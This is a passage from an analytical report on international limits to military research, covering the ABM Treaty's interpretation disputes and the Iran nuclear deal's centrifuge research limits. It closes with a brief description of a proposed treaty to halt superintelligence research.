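Those records, many of which the government released in 1987, considerably strengthen the narrow reading. In August 1971 Nixon instructed the delegation to seek a ban on developing and testing mobile and space-based systems of every kind, including future ones. The Americans proposed wording that mentioned "other devices", and in early September the Soviet delegation offered the phrase "ABM systems" instead. At a meeting on 15 September the American negotiator Sidney Graybeal asked Karpov whether the Soviet phrase covered any type of present or future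 component, and Karpov agreed that it did.

Sofaer noted that Soviet negotiators kept objecting to limits on future systems that autumn. Harbour argues that they did so because the two sides had not yet settled what to do about fixed lasers and because Soviet officials feared accidentally restricting their air defences. Paul Nitze, by then a Reagan adviser, was the only American negotiator who came to support the broad reading.

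Each country's behavior after 1972 is weaker evidence, because neither had been able to build a full-scale space-based laser to test. Official statements are more useful. From 1979 until the change of policy, the US government's annual reports on arms control treated testing space-based lasers as illegal. A Soviet general gave the same interpretation in 1983.

The negotiating record makes the narrow reading much more likely to be correct, but the negotiators could have avoided the argument. Irish suggests that Article II would have been clear if its definition of an ABM system had included the words "whether based on current or new physical principles or technologies".

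### How Congress held the line

The Senate had approved the treaty after officials explained it to senators, and Sofaer now argued that a president could disregard many of those explanations. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned Reagan early in 1987 that a sudden reinterpretation would provoke a constitutional confrontation. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reports that in March he accused Sofaer of repeatedly misrepresenting what officials and senators had said in 1972. Sofaer withdrew his claim that the ratification record supported him and blamed young lawyers on his staff.

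Nunn and Senator Carl Levin then proposed to deny money to any SDI test that went beyond the narrow reading. Congress passed a modified version late in 1987 and renewed similar restrictions in later years. Harbour notes that the administration kept the law from explicitly linking the restriction to the treaty. This mattered little in practice, since the Defense Department could not carry out a test that Congress refused to fund.

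The narrow reading thus survived without a ruling from any court or international body, and the Clinton administration officially adopted it in 1993. The Soviet Union had no legislature comparable to Congress that could hold its programme to a disputed interpretation.

### One laser under both readings

The practical difference between the readings is easiest to see by following a single space-based laser through its development:

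| Stage | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists study the beam in a laboratory | Allowed | Allowed |
| Engineers put a weak laser in orbit to test pointing and tracking | Allowed if it cannot do an interceptor's job and they do not test it in an ABM mode | Allowed |
| A prototype weapon in orbit fires at a missile in flight | Banned | Allowed |
| The armed forces deploy the weapon | Banned without an amendment | Banned without an amendment |

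A real project, called Zenith Star, fell between the second and third rows. The plan was to put a laser of about two megawatts in orbit with a mirror four metres wide. The mirror would concentrate the beam to a brightness of about 10^18 watts per steradian, a unit of solid angle. Dividing the brightness by the square of the distance gives the intensity at the target. At 500 kilometres, or 500,000 metres, this is

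10^18 / (500,000)^2 = 4 million watts per square metre.

By a common rough estimate, about 10 million joules per square metre will destroy a missile with no special protection. The laser would need to hold its beam on one spot for

10 million / 4 million = 2.5 seconds.

The Defense Department concluded in 1988 that the Zenith Star laser would comply even with the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, although it sounds like a weapon that could substitute for an interceptor. The department said that the laser turned too slowly to follow most missiles and that its batteries would run down within half an hour. The target rockets would accelerate downward instead of upward, so the department did not consider them to be on the path of a strategic missile.

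Some of these limitations were real, especially the slow turning. But a rival watching from outside could not have confirmed them, and engineers might have removed them later. In 1988 Brent Scowcroft, who soon became national security adviser to the first President Bush, proposed a more sensible test, which was to ask whether Americans would object if they saw the Soviet Union do the same thing. Zenith Star would clearly have failed that test. It never flew, and its cost of around $2 billion made it an obvious target for budget cuts.

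Engineers also found ways around the line. They could test parts of a planned space-based interceptor by launching them from a fixed pad at a legal range, as long as the parts did not go into orbit. The ban on space-based testing made their tests less realistic but did not stop them from learning.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The clearest violation of the treaty was a large Soviet phased-array radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, which American satellites photographed under construction in 1983. The treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory.

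Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted from the size limit. It looked much like their early-warning radars, but a photograph could not prove what they would use it for. By March 1987, Reagan had reported the radar to Congress as a violation six times, according to the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1987), and the Soviet government still denied that it was one.

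Later that year Soviet officials let a group from the US Congress visit the site, although the treaty did not require inspections. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it. Former Soviet officials later explained that their early-warning network had a gap in the north-east. To fill it legally, the Soviet Union would have had to build in much more remote places, at greater expense.

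So the radar was probably not the start of the nationwide missile defence that some American officials had feared, but it still violated the treaty. National technical means worked well, since satellites found the radar years before it could operate. The Standing Consultative Commission worked less well, because it could not make the Soviet Union admit the violation or stop building.

The Soviet Union had its own complaint about new American early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain, which were outside US territory. The United States replied that it was modernising radars that already existed when the treaty took effect, but neither side persuaded the other.

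### Speed and range, 1997

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted better defences against short- and medium-range missiles. The treaty allowed these, but a good enough defence against medium-range missiles can also stop some long-range ones. Article VI did not specify how much capability against long-range missiles would break the treaty.

Negotiators tried to settle the question with numbers. On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two "demarcation" agreements, which separated the defences the treaty limited from those it did not:

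| Interceptor | Fastest target allowed in tests | Longest-range target allowed in tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km per second | 5 km per second | 3,500 km | Legal |
| Over 3 km per second | 5 km per second | 3,500 km | Each country judges whether it is legal |
| Based in space | None | None | Banned |

The range and speed figures for targets are linked because a missile has to travel faster to go farther. A missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres reaches about 5 kilometres per second, while warheads from an intercontinental missile arrive at about 7. A country that tested its interceptors only against the slower targets could not be sure they would work against the faster ones.

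The figures were much easier to check than the word "capabilities", since radars can measure a target's speed. But they limited testing and did not cap interceptor speed. A fast interceptor might have been able to stop a long-range missile even if nobody had ever tested it against one.

The agreements also ran into trouble in Washington. In *Senate Should Block the White House's End Run on the ABM Treaty*, published in March 1997 before the signing, Spring (1997) accused President Clinton of planning to alter the treaty without the Senate's consent. Clinton later agreed to submit the changes to the Senate but left office without doing so. Russia's parliament approved the agreements in 2000, but they never took effect.

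### Withdrawal

The treaty had no expiry date, but either country could leave after six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that President George W. Bush gave notice to Russia and three other former Soviet republics on 13 December 2001. He argued that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire long-range missiles. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

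President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. START II had never taken effect, so the immediate loss was small. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a manoeuvring glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to American missile defences and the withdrawal.

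The United States deployed its first long-range interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and added others in California. By the end of 2017 it had 44. The treaty had allowed 100, but not at these locations. The interceptors have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests.

### Did the treaty slow missile defence?

Critics of the treaty thought its limits on testing were the main obstacle to missile defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued in 1987 that planning for some important SDI projects could not begin until the government adopted the broad reading. A few years later, the foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* argued more broadly that the treaty kept the United States from fielding the most modern and efficient defences.

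The evidence that the treaty mattered is strongest for defences at sea. In October 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, postponed tests in which a ship's radar would have tracked long-range missile targets, because the tests might have violated the treaty. After the United States withdrew, the navy was free to run such tests. In November 2020 an interceptor launched from a ship destroyed a target that imitated an intercontinental missile, a test that Article V would have prohibited.

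For lasers and other space weapons, technology and cost seem to have been bigger obstacles than the treaty. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) describes a study by an American Physical Society panel, which found that scientists would need at least ten more years of research to judge whether such weapons could work. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the study's reviewers, said that the narrow reading of the treaty would not significantly hold back a sound research programme. By 1990, SDI had spent more than $20 billion while following that reading.

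Orbital motion also limits space-based interceptors, regardless of any treaty. Satellites in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so only a small part of the fleet is near an enemy's missiles at any moment. In 1990 the United States planned to orbit more than 4,000 small interceptors called "brilliant pebbles". If one in twenty had been close enough to act when an attack began, only about 200 could have taken part. Faster-burning missiles would have reduced the number further by giving the interceptors less time. The Clinton administration ended the project in 1993.

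The years after 2002 provide a partial test of the two explanations. The United States was no longer bound by the treaty, but it put no interceptors in orbit in the next two decades, which suggests that the treaty had not been the main obstacle to weapons in space. The Airborne Laser, a converted Boeing 747, shot down a missile in a test in 2010, but the Defense Department dropped it soon afterwards because the aircraft would have had to fly dangerously close to enemy territory.

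The comparison is imperfect because the Cold War was over, so the United States had less reason to build a huge defence, and because engineers might have been further along in 2002 if they had been able to test in space since the 1980s. However, the closing of the North Dakota site in 1976 supports the same conclusion as the later evidence, because the United States gave up a defence that the treaty allowed. The treaty probably delayed sea-based and other mobile defences by some years, but space-based ones would have been slow to arrive even without it.

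### Interceptors in space since 2025

Cheaper rockets have since revived the idea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. In July 2025 Congress provided $5.6 billion for defences that would attack missiles from space or soon after launch, and in November the US Space Force began awarding contracts for competing prototypes.

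The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that enough space-based interceptors to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. Lower launch prices had cut its earlier estimates by more than a third. In 2026 the interceptors were still at the prototype stage, and the United States had not deployed any in orbit. Russia and China object to the plan, but no treaty now prevents any country from developing, testing or deploying non-nuclear interceptors in space.

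## The Iran nuclear deal's limits on centrifuge research

The test bans, the missile treaties and the ABM Treaty did not restrict laboratory research. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits that applied much earlier in the development process, in a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The deal's text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), specifies which types of centrifuge Iranian engineers could work on, how many they could run together and in which buildings. It also bans one kind of computer modelling.

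The UN Security Council had first tried a complete ban, ordering Iran in December 2006 to suspend all work related to enriching uranium, including research and development. Iran refused. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that sanctions slowed the programme, but that Iran kept enriching, installed more centrifuges and continued research on new types. By 2015 the negotiators were therefore bargaining over how far Iran would limit its research in return for an end to sanctions.

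### Why a better centrifuge matters

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. To raise the percentage, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into a centrifuge, a machine with a tall cylindrical rotor that spins at very high speed. The molecules with the heavier uranium-238 move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Engineers therefore connect many centrifuges in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas on to the next.

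The separative work unit (SWU) measures this effort. Suppose a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, and their uranium-235 fractions are *f*, *p* and *w*. The work in SWU is

*P* × V(*p*) + *W* × V(*w*) − *F* × V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units (SWU) if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) estimates that one bomb requires about 4,000 SWU, which would produce about 21 kilograms at that rate.

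Breakout here means the time a country would need to make enough uranium for one bomb. Ignoring the time to set up the machines, it is roughly

work needed / (number of machines × output per machine).

The deal limited all three terms. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, which stopped it from completing much of the enrichment work in advance. For ten years it could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s, its oldest model. The research limits were meant to limit the third term, the output per centrifuge.

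An IR-1 does about 0.8 SWU a year, according to Voûte and Lincy (2021), in *Beyond the IR-1*, a study of Iran's centrifuges. The permitted machines could therefore do

5,060 × 0.8 = 4,048 SWU a year,

or about one bomb's worth. US officials also estimated breakout under the deal at a year, up from two or three months in 2013. The close match is partly luck, since the official estimate also counted the 300 kilograms of enriched uranium as a head start.

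Longer and faster rotors separate more uranium, but they are more likely to break apart. The IR-1 has aluminium rotors and comes from a European design that the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole in the 1970s. Iran's later machines mostly use carbon fibre, which is lighter and stronger. The most important of them is the IR-6, for which Iran claims an output of 10 SWU a year. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) gives lower figures, based on information from officials who knew the machine.

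| Estimate of IR-6 output | SWU a year | IR-6 machines needed to match 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's claim | 10 | 405 |
| Achieved in tests | 6.8 | 596 |
| Expected in a full production cascade | 6.5 | 623 |

The lowest estimate is probably the most useful, because a country that wants a bomb has to run full cascades. By that estimate, 623 IR-6s could replace 5,060 IR-1s. The institute also rates the IR-1 slightly higher, at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU. If the IR-1 produces 1.0 SWU, Iran would need about 780 IR-6s.

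Fewer machines are easier to hide. Voûte and Lincy estimate that 3,000 IR-6s would fit into about 3,000 square metres. At the same density, 623 would need about 620 square metres, roughly one and a half basketball courts. Voûte and Lincy also calculate that a secret plant with 3,000 IR-6s could make enough uranium for five warheads in ten months, assuming 8 SWU per machine. At 6.5 SWU per machine, it would take just over a year.

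Better centrifuges also have a civilian use. In October 2015 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called for an industry that could do 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years. That would take about 237,000 IR-1s, but Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, had room for just over 50,000 machines. With IR-6s, Iran would need about 29,000. Because the same machine can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or a bomb, an engineer improving the IR-6 could be working towards either or both.

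### What engineers could test

Annex I of the deal limited research by naming the permitted centrifuges. For ten years, Iran could test only four types with uranium. It could run three others only in mechanical tests without uranium. The deal set most of the numbers below, and Iran's long-term research plan, discussed later, set the rest.

| Model | Tests with uranium | Mechanical tests |
|---|---|---|
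| IR-2m | None | Up to 2 single machines |
| IR-4 | One machine, and a cascade of up to 10 | Up to 2 |
| IR-5 | One machine | Up to 2 |
| IR-6 | Single machines, then about 10, then about 20 | Up to 2 |
| IR-6s | None | Up to 2 |
| IR-7 | None | Up to 2 |
| IR-8 | Single machines, then 3, about 10 and about 20 | Up to 2 |

After eight and a half years, in July 2024, Iran could begin running up to 30 IR-6s and up to 30 IR-8s together. For 15 years, it could test centrifuges with uranium only at one pilot plant at Natanz, and do mechanical tests only there or at a research centre in Tehran. For ten years, it also could not pursue any other way of enriching uranium, including lasers, so that engineers could not avoid the centrifuge limits by switching methods.

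These limits set Iran's research back in some areas. Iran had to dismantle the full cascades of 164 IR-2m and 164 IR-4 centrifuges it had been running at the pilot plant and put the machines in storage. It also had to reduce the pipework on the test lines to suit small cascades.

Engineers need to test centrifuges in cascades as well as singly, because each machine's gas flow depends on its neighbours and some faults appear only after a long run. Such tests matter for the IR-4 because its bellows, the flexible joint between its rotors, is made of carbon fibre, which cracks more easily than the steel in the IR-2m. The Institute for Science and International Security reported that the IR-4 had not worked well, although Iran had been testing it since 2009.

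Iran's research also had to leave it with no enriched uranium. At the pilot plant, Iran had to rejoin the pipes carrying enriched and depleted gas from the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, and weld them so that nobody could draw off either stream. For example, if a cascade splits 100 kilograms of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) into 10 kilograms at 2.5% and 90 kilograms at 0.512%, engineers can measure both streams to learn how well the machines work. The streams then mix back into 100 kilograms at 0.711%.

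Thirty IR-6 centrifuges under test do about 195 separative work units a year, so they would need about 20 years to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb from natural uranium. The negotiators restricted such small tests mainly because of what the engineers would learn from them.

However, the deal did not freeze the performance of permitted centrifuges. The institute found nothing in the deal that stopped Iran from making the IR-4's rotor spin faster. SALT II had left a similar gap because it defined a new missile by its size and weight but not its accuracy.

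### Modelling a centrifuge and modelling a bomb

Paragraph 43 of Annex I dealt with entirely new centrifuges. Iran could keep designing them through computer modelling and simulation, including at universities. But for ten years it could build a prototype for mechanical testing only after giving a full presentation to the Joint Commission, which included all parties to the deal, and receiving its approval. The commission normally decided by consensus, so any one of the other governments could block a prototype.

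The rule allowed computer simulation but restricted the building of prototypes. Simulating gas flow in a rotor takes a computer and some engineers, and the same methods have many innocent uses. Inspectors would have had little chance of finding all such work, and a ban would have covered ordinary university research. Prototypes were easier to monitor because they need rotors, which inspectors were already counting.

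The compromise let Iran make some progress. By the end of the ten years, its engineers could have had a set of new designs ready to build, but they would not have known which ones worked. Computer models can predict the speeds at which a rotor will vibrate dangerously, but they are much less reliable for predicting whether a new bearing will wear out or a carbon-fibre joint will crack.

Section T of the same annex is much stricter. Iran promised not to engage in four activities that could contribute to a nuclear explosive:

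- designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices
- work on systems that set off conventional explosive at many points at once, as a bomb does to crush its core
- work on high-speed cameras and flash X-ray equipment suitable for developing a bomb
- work on explosively driven neutron sources, which can start a chain reaction at the right moment.

The Joint Commission could approve the detonation systems and the cameras for non-nuclear purposes, as long as they were monitored. The bans on computer models and neutron sources had no such exception. Section T also had no expiry date, whereas most of the centrifuge limits lasted 10 or 15 years.

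The deal let Iranian scientists freely simulate a new centrifuge but not a nuclear explosion, although both are done in code on a computer and are about equally hard to see from outside. The two differed in purpose, because Iran had no accepted civilian reason to simulate a bomb, while nuclear weapon states rely on such simulations to maintain their warheads. Iran also had a history of such work, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled nuclear explosive devices before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Much of its evidence came from documents that other governments had supplied.

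The parties soon disagreed about whether anyone could check Iran's compliance with Section T. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that his agency's tools were limited. He pointed out that other parts of the deal required Iran to make declarations or give inspectors access, but he saw no such commitment in Section T. Russia argued that checking compliance with the section was not the IAEA's job. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, replied that without inspections the deal was "an empty promise".

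The deal's wording supports the IAEA's legal position better than Russia's. Section T is part of the deal, and the preamble asks the IAEA to verify the deal's "nuclear-related measures". The access rules also let inspectors ask to visit an undeclared site where they suspect activities "inconsistent with the JCPOA".

The ban on computer modelling was hard to verify. Inspectors could visit an explosives range and ask what a camera was for, but if they suspected a secret computer model, they first had to know which building to ask about. Settling a dispute over access could then take 24 days: 14 for talks with Iran, 7 for the Joint Commission and 3 for Iran to comply. Uranium leaves traces that swabs can pick up long after it has been removed, but someone can copy and delete a computer file in minutes. The ban still had some value, because a defector or a stolen document that revealed such modelling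 would have proved a violation without any argument about its purpose. It could therefore help to punish modelling that came to light, but it gave little assurance that none was going on.

### Counting rotors

The centrifuge limits were much easier to check. Negotiators focused on two components, rotor tubes and bellows, because they are difficult to make and every advanced machine depends on them. The deal required Iran, for 20 years, to let the IAEA number and count all of these parts, including those inside finished centrifuges, and to report every change to the inventory.

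Iran also had to declare the equipment that made the parts, including flow-forming machines, which shape metal tubes, and filament-winding machines, which wrap carbon fibre around a mould. The IAEA would use cameras and seals to check whether Iran used this equipment only for permitted centrifuges. Inspectors could then follow a rotor from the workshop to the test stand or storage hall. Anyone who wanted to build a secret plant would have had to make rotors elsewhere or divert them from a monitored workshop.

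IAEA inspectors had regular access to the Natanz buildings, including daily access on request. Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors and electronic seals that reported their status from inside the sites. The IAEA had to confirm each year that the nature and scale of Iran's research matched its long-term plan.

Inspectors could learn far more than a satellite could have shown, but their counting had to start from what Iran declared. They were unlikely to notice an unknown workshop unless intelligence, purchases abroad or a discrepancy in the records led them to it. The deal required many sensitive imports to go through a UN-approved channel, which made it harder to buy from abroad for a secret workshop.

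### A voluntary plan

Iran's government had long insisted that it had a right to enrich uranium, and the deal let it present the limits as its own choice. The text calls them "voluntary measures". Many of the research paragraphs begin with "Consistent with its plan", meaning the long-term enrichment and research plan that Iran gave to the IAEA. In paragraph 52, Iran promised to abide by this plan, which it had negotiated in detail with the other parties.

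People disagreed about how much this wording mattered. Chin and Lincy called the plan "neither restrictive nor binding". The Institute for Science and International Security thought it contained major limits, but worried that Iran might change a voluntary commitment on its own, leaving the other parties without a clear remedy. The wording mattered less for the first ten years, because Annex I repeated most of the research limits. After that, much of the detail came from the plan.

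The plan was also secret until July 2016, when the Associated Press obtained it. It described how Iran would move to better machines between years 11 and 13, and it included an unusual rule that exchanged quality for quantity. Iran could install 3,500 IR-4s or IR-2ms if each did 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each did 5 or more. In between, the number fell as the output rose, so the total stayed at about 12,500 SWU:

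- 3,500 × 3.6 = 12,600
- 2,500 × 5 = 12,500

But the number of machines allowed stopped falling at 2,500. If engineers raised each machine's output to 6 SWU, Iran could still install 2,500 of them, for a total of 15,000 SWU. The institute pointed out that this gave Iran a reason to improve its centrifuges beyond 5 SWU. A limit on total output would have removed that reason.

The institute expected Iran to have a capacity of about 14,600 SWU a year by the end of year 13, counting one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s. This was roughly three times the capacity at the start, and the institute estimated that breakout time would fall from twelve months to four. Critics of the deal saw this as its main weakness, since the limits delayed better centrifuges without preventing them. Supporters could reply that a ten-year delay was valuable and that some safeguards would continue for 20 or 25 years.

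Iran also secured a clause in the preamble saying that the parties should not treat the deal's provisions as setting precedents for any other state or for principles of international law. The clause does not affect whether the deal's methods worked, but it shows how worried governments can be that an exceptional limit on research will become a general rule.

### The record to 2018

The deal formally took effect in October 2015. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps it required, and the first round of sanctions relief began. The time limits on research were counted from that day. Iran mostly kept to the deal, and the IAEA repeatedly verified that it was carrying out its commitments. In July 2017 Chin and Lincy, critics of the deal, still judged that Iran was "largely adhering" to the main restrictions, although it was pressing against some of them. Iran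 had twice exceeded a limit of 130 tonnes on heavy water, which some reactors use.

Smaller disputes also arose over centrifuges. The deal let Iran make parts only as its plan required, but did not define how many spares were "consistent" with that plan. In 2016 the institute reported that Iran seemed to be making, or trying to make, more parts than it needed for replacements.

Iran continued its research under the limits. Its engineers first fed uranium into an IR-8 in January 2017, a year after the limits began, as the plan allowed. By September 2018 Iran claimed that a new factory could make rotors for up to 60 IR-6s a day. The claim may have been exaggerated, but it suggests that Iran wanted to be ready to make many more machines than it could legally install.

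President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its sanctions. Iran had not broken the research limits in any way the IAEA treated as a serious violation. Iran had accepted the limits in exchange for trade and oil income, and as it lost much of that income, it had less reason to keep to them.

### Iran drops the limits

Iran waited a year and then gave up its commitments in steps. It argued that the deal let a party stop meeting its obligations if sanctions returned. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level. In September President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge research.

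Within days IAEA inspectors found that Iran had installed, or was installing, 30 IR-6s at the pilot plant, the number the deal would have allowed from July 2024. Later that month they found that test cascades had begun to accumulate enriched uranium or were ready to do so. According to Voûte and Lincy, the IR-6 cascade had 72 machines in early 2020, 135 by that June and 164 by August 2021, when Iran was using it to enrich uranium to 60%. Under the long-term plan, Iran would not have tested a full cascade of up to 150 IR-6s until mid-2027.

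The speed of this expansion suggests that the limits had been holding back the IR-6. The IR-8 progressed much more slowly. The plan would have let Iran move on to 3, 10 and then 20 machines before the end of year 8, but in late 2021, two years after dropping every limit, Iran was still testing IR-8s one at a time. Technical difficulties, and perhaps a decision to concentrate on the IR-6, seem to have slowed it more than the deal did. Meanwhile, Iran had begun testing machines that the deal did not permit, including the IR-9. That machine is more than five metres tall, and Iran claims it has a capacity of 40 to 50 SWU a year.

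Monitoring weakened over the same period. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, was assassinated in November 2020. Agahi (2026) recounts in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* that Iran's parliament then passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20%, use more advanced centrifuges and reduce some IAEA monitoring unless sanctions ended. In June 2021 Iran removed four IAEA cameras from a centrifuge workshop at Karaj after what it described as sabotage, and at first refused to replace them. In June 2022 it removed 27 more cameras at several sites.

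The IAEA then said it had lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran was making. A new agreement could bring the cameras back, but inspectors would have only Iranian records and whatever machines they could find to show what Iran had made in the meantime. An error of a few hundred machines could matter a great deal, because 623 IR-6s would match the entire enrichment capacity the deal had allowed.

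### Machines and knowledge

When the United States and Iran discussed restoring the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran's uranium stockpile was an easier problem than its engineers' new experience. Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 and could do so again. It could also put its new centrifuges into storage. But its engineers had learned from running large cascades of IR-6s. Voûte and Lincy concluded that no return to the deal could reverse such advances, and that some of the increase in Iran's nuclear capability would be permanent. By early 2022 US officials expected a restored deal to leave a breakout time well short of a year.

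A basic weakness of limits on research is that a state cannot give back what it learns from a forbidden experiment, whereas it can usually give up enriched uranium that exceeds a cap. The timing of a violation therefore matters more for research limits. If inspectors discover the violation after engineers have learned what they wanted, even full compliance later does not restore the earlier position.

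Still, "irreversible" can overstate what Iran gained. To enrich uranium with IR-6 centrifuges, Iran would need rotors, carbon fibre, uranium and a site as well as the knowledge of how to build the machines. Each of these materials and the site would take time to obtain and give intelligence agencies something to look for. Skills can also fade if engineers stop using them, as American manufacturers found when they tried to make Fogbank again. Iran's knowledge mainly shortened the time it would need to rebuild. Limits on machines and material were still useful, but a deal based only on the old numbers would be less effective than before.

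Agahi argues that even killing scientists does not eliminate their knowledge, because they have usually trained others. She points instead to American programmes of the 1990s that found civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists. The scientists kept their knowledge but had less temptation to sell it. This approach seems better suited to a collapsed state with unemployed experts than to Iran, whose government still wants its scientists to work on enrichment.

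### Strikes and restored sanctions, 2025

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That stockpile had shortened its breakout time more than any new centrifuge could. By the formula above, turning 60% uranium into 90% takes only about 2.2 SWU per kilogram of product, if the waste still contains 20% uranium-235. The 21 kilograms for a bomb would need about 46 SWU, compared with 4,000 from natural uranium. In principle, a test cascade of 30 IR-6s could do that in about three months, and a full cascade of 164 in little more than two weeks. Small research cascades that were almost useless for making a bomb under the 2015 deal had become dangerous because the stockpile was no longer limited.

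Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. The strikes did extensive damage, and at least 14 nuclear scientists reportedly died. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors because of the danger. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. Experts said Iran had other scientists who could continue the work, although replacing the most experienced would take longer.

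In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began a procedure in the Security Council to restore the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. The sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China said this had no legal force, and in October Iran declared the whole deal over. The governments that restored the sanctions considered the 2006 order to be in force again, including its demand that Iran suspend all research on enrichment, which was stricter than the 2015 deal's limits on centrifuge research. But inspectors had no access to the enrichment sites, so they could not verify whether Iran complied.

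### War and talks, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, and on 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons, and that the two sides agreed Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. They left the question of enrichment to a final agreement, which they hoped to reach within 60 days.

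In the meantime Iran would keep its nuclear programme at the "status quo", which the memorandum did not define. *How the MOU's "Nuclear Status Quo" Negates a Good Iran Deal* (Ruhe, 2026) is a critical analysis from a hawkish American institute. Ruhe thinks the two governments probably understood the term to mean no centrifuge manufacturing or research at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan. If so, it is a total ban on research at the known sites, but mostly because the equipment there lies under rubble. Ruhe worries that Iran could be working with centrifuges at undeclared sites, such as Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried complex near Natanz that no inspector has visited.

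The 2015 deal required an initial inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, so Ruhe is too harsh when he blames it for failing to set a baseline for Iran's centrifuges. But that record is now badly out of date, and he is reasonable to demand that Iran account for its entire centrifuge inventory before talks go any further.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, criticised the memorandum on related grounds. It was unsure whether Iran would comply with written provisions, but "virtually certain it will ignore unwritten ones", and it recommended wording as precise as the 2015 text. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) agreed that many old provisions could be useful, but warned against copying the deal because Iran's programme and its possible routes to a bomb had changed so much.

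The publicly reported American demands have mostly concerned enrichment and the stockpile. Trump suggested in June that he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, while Iran wanted a shorter suspension. A suspension would presumably stop tests with uranium, but it might not stop engineers from spinning new rotors without uranium, making parts or simulating new designs, all of which the 2015 deal addressed separately. Unless a new agreement also covers this work, Iran could come out of a 15-year pause with much better centrifuges.

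Fighting resumed within two weeks of the signing, and the 60 days passed without a final agreement. On 5 November an Iranian official said Iran had sent Washington a nuclear proposal but would discuss it only after the United States met seven demands, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Ten days later Iran's foreign ministry said there had been no recent nuclear talks and Iran did not intend to suspend or reduce enrichment, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). By 21 November the negotiations had stalled over the enriched uranium, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

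## Proposals to restrict AI research by international agreement

Recent proposals would restrict AI research in every country that joined, whereas the Iran deal restricted only one country's research on centrifuges. They would also apply to a technology that companies already sell around the world. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American group that expects a catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

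The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members could launch narrow cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence as a last resort. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

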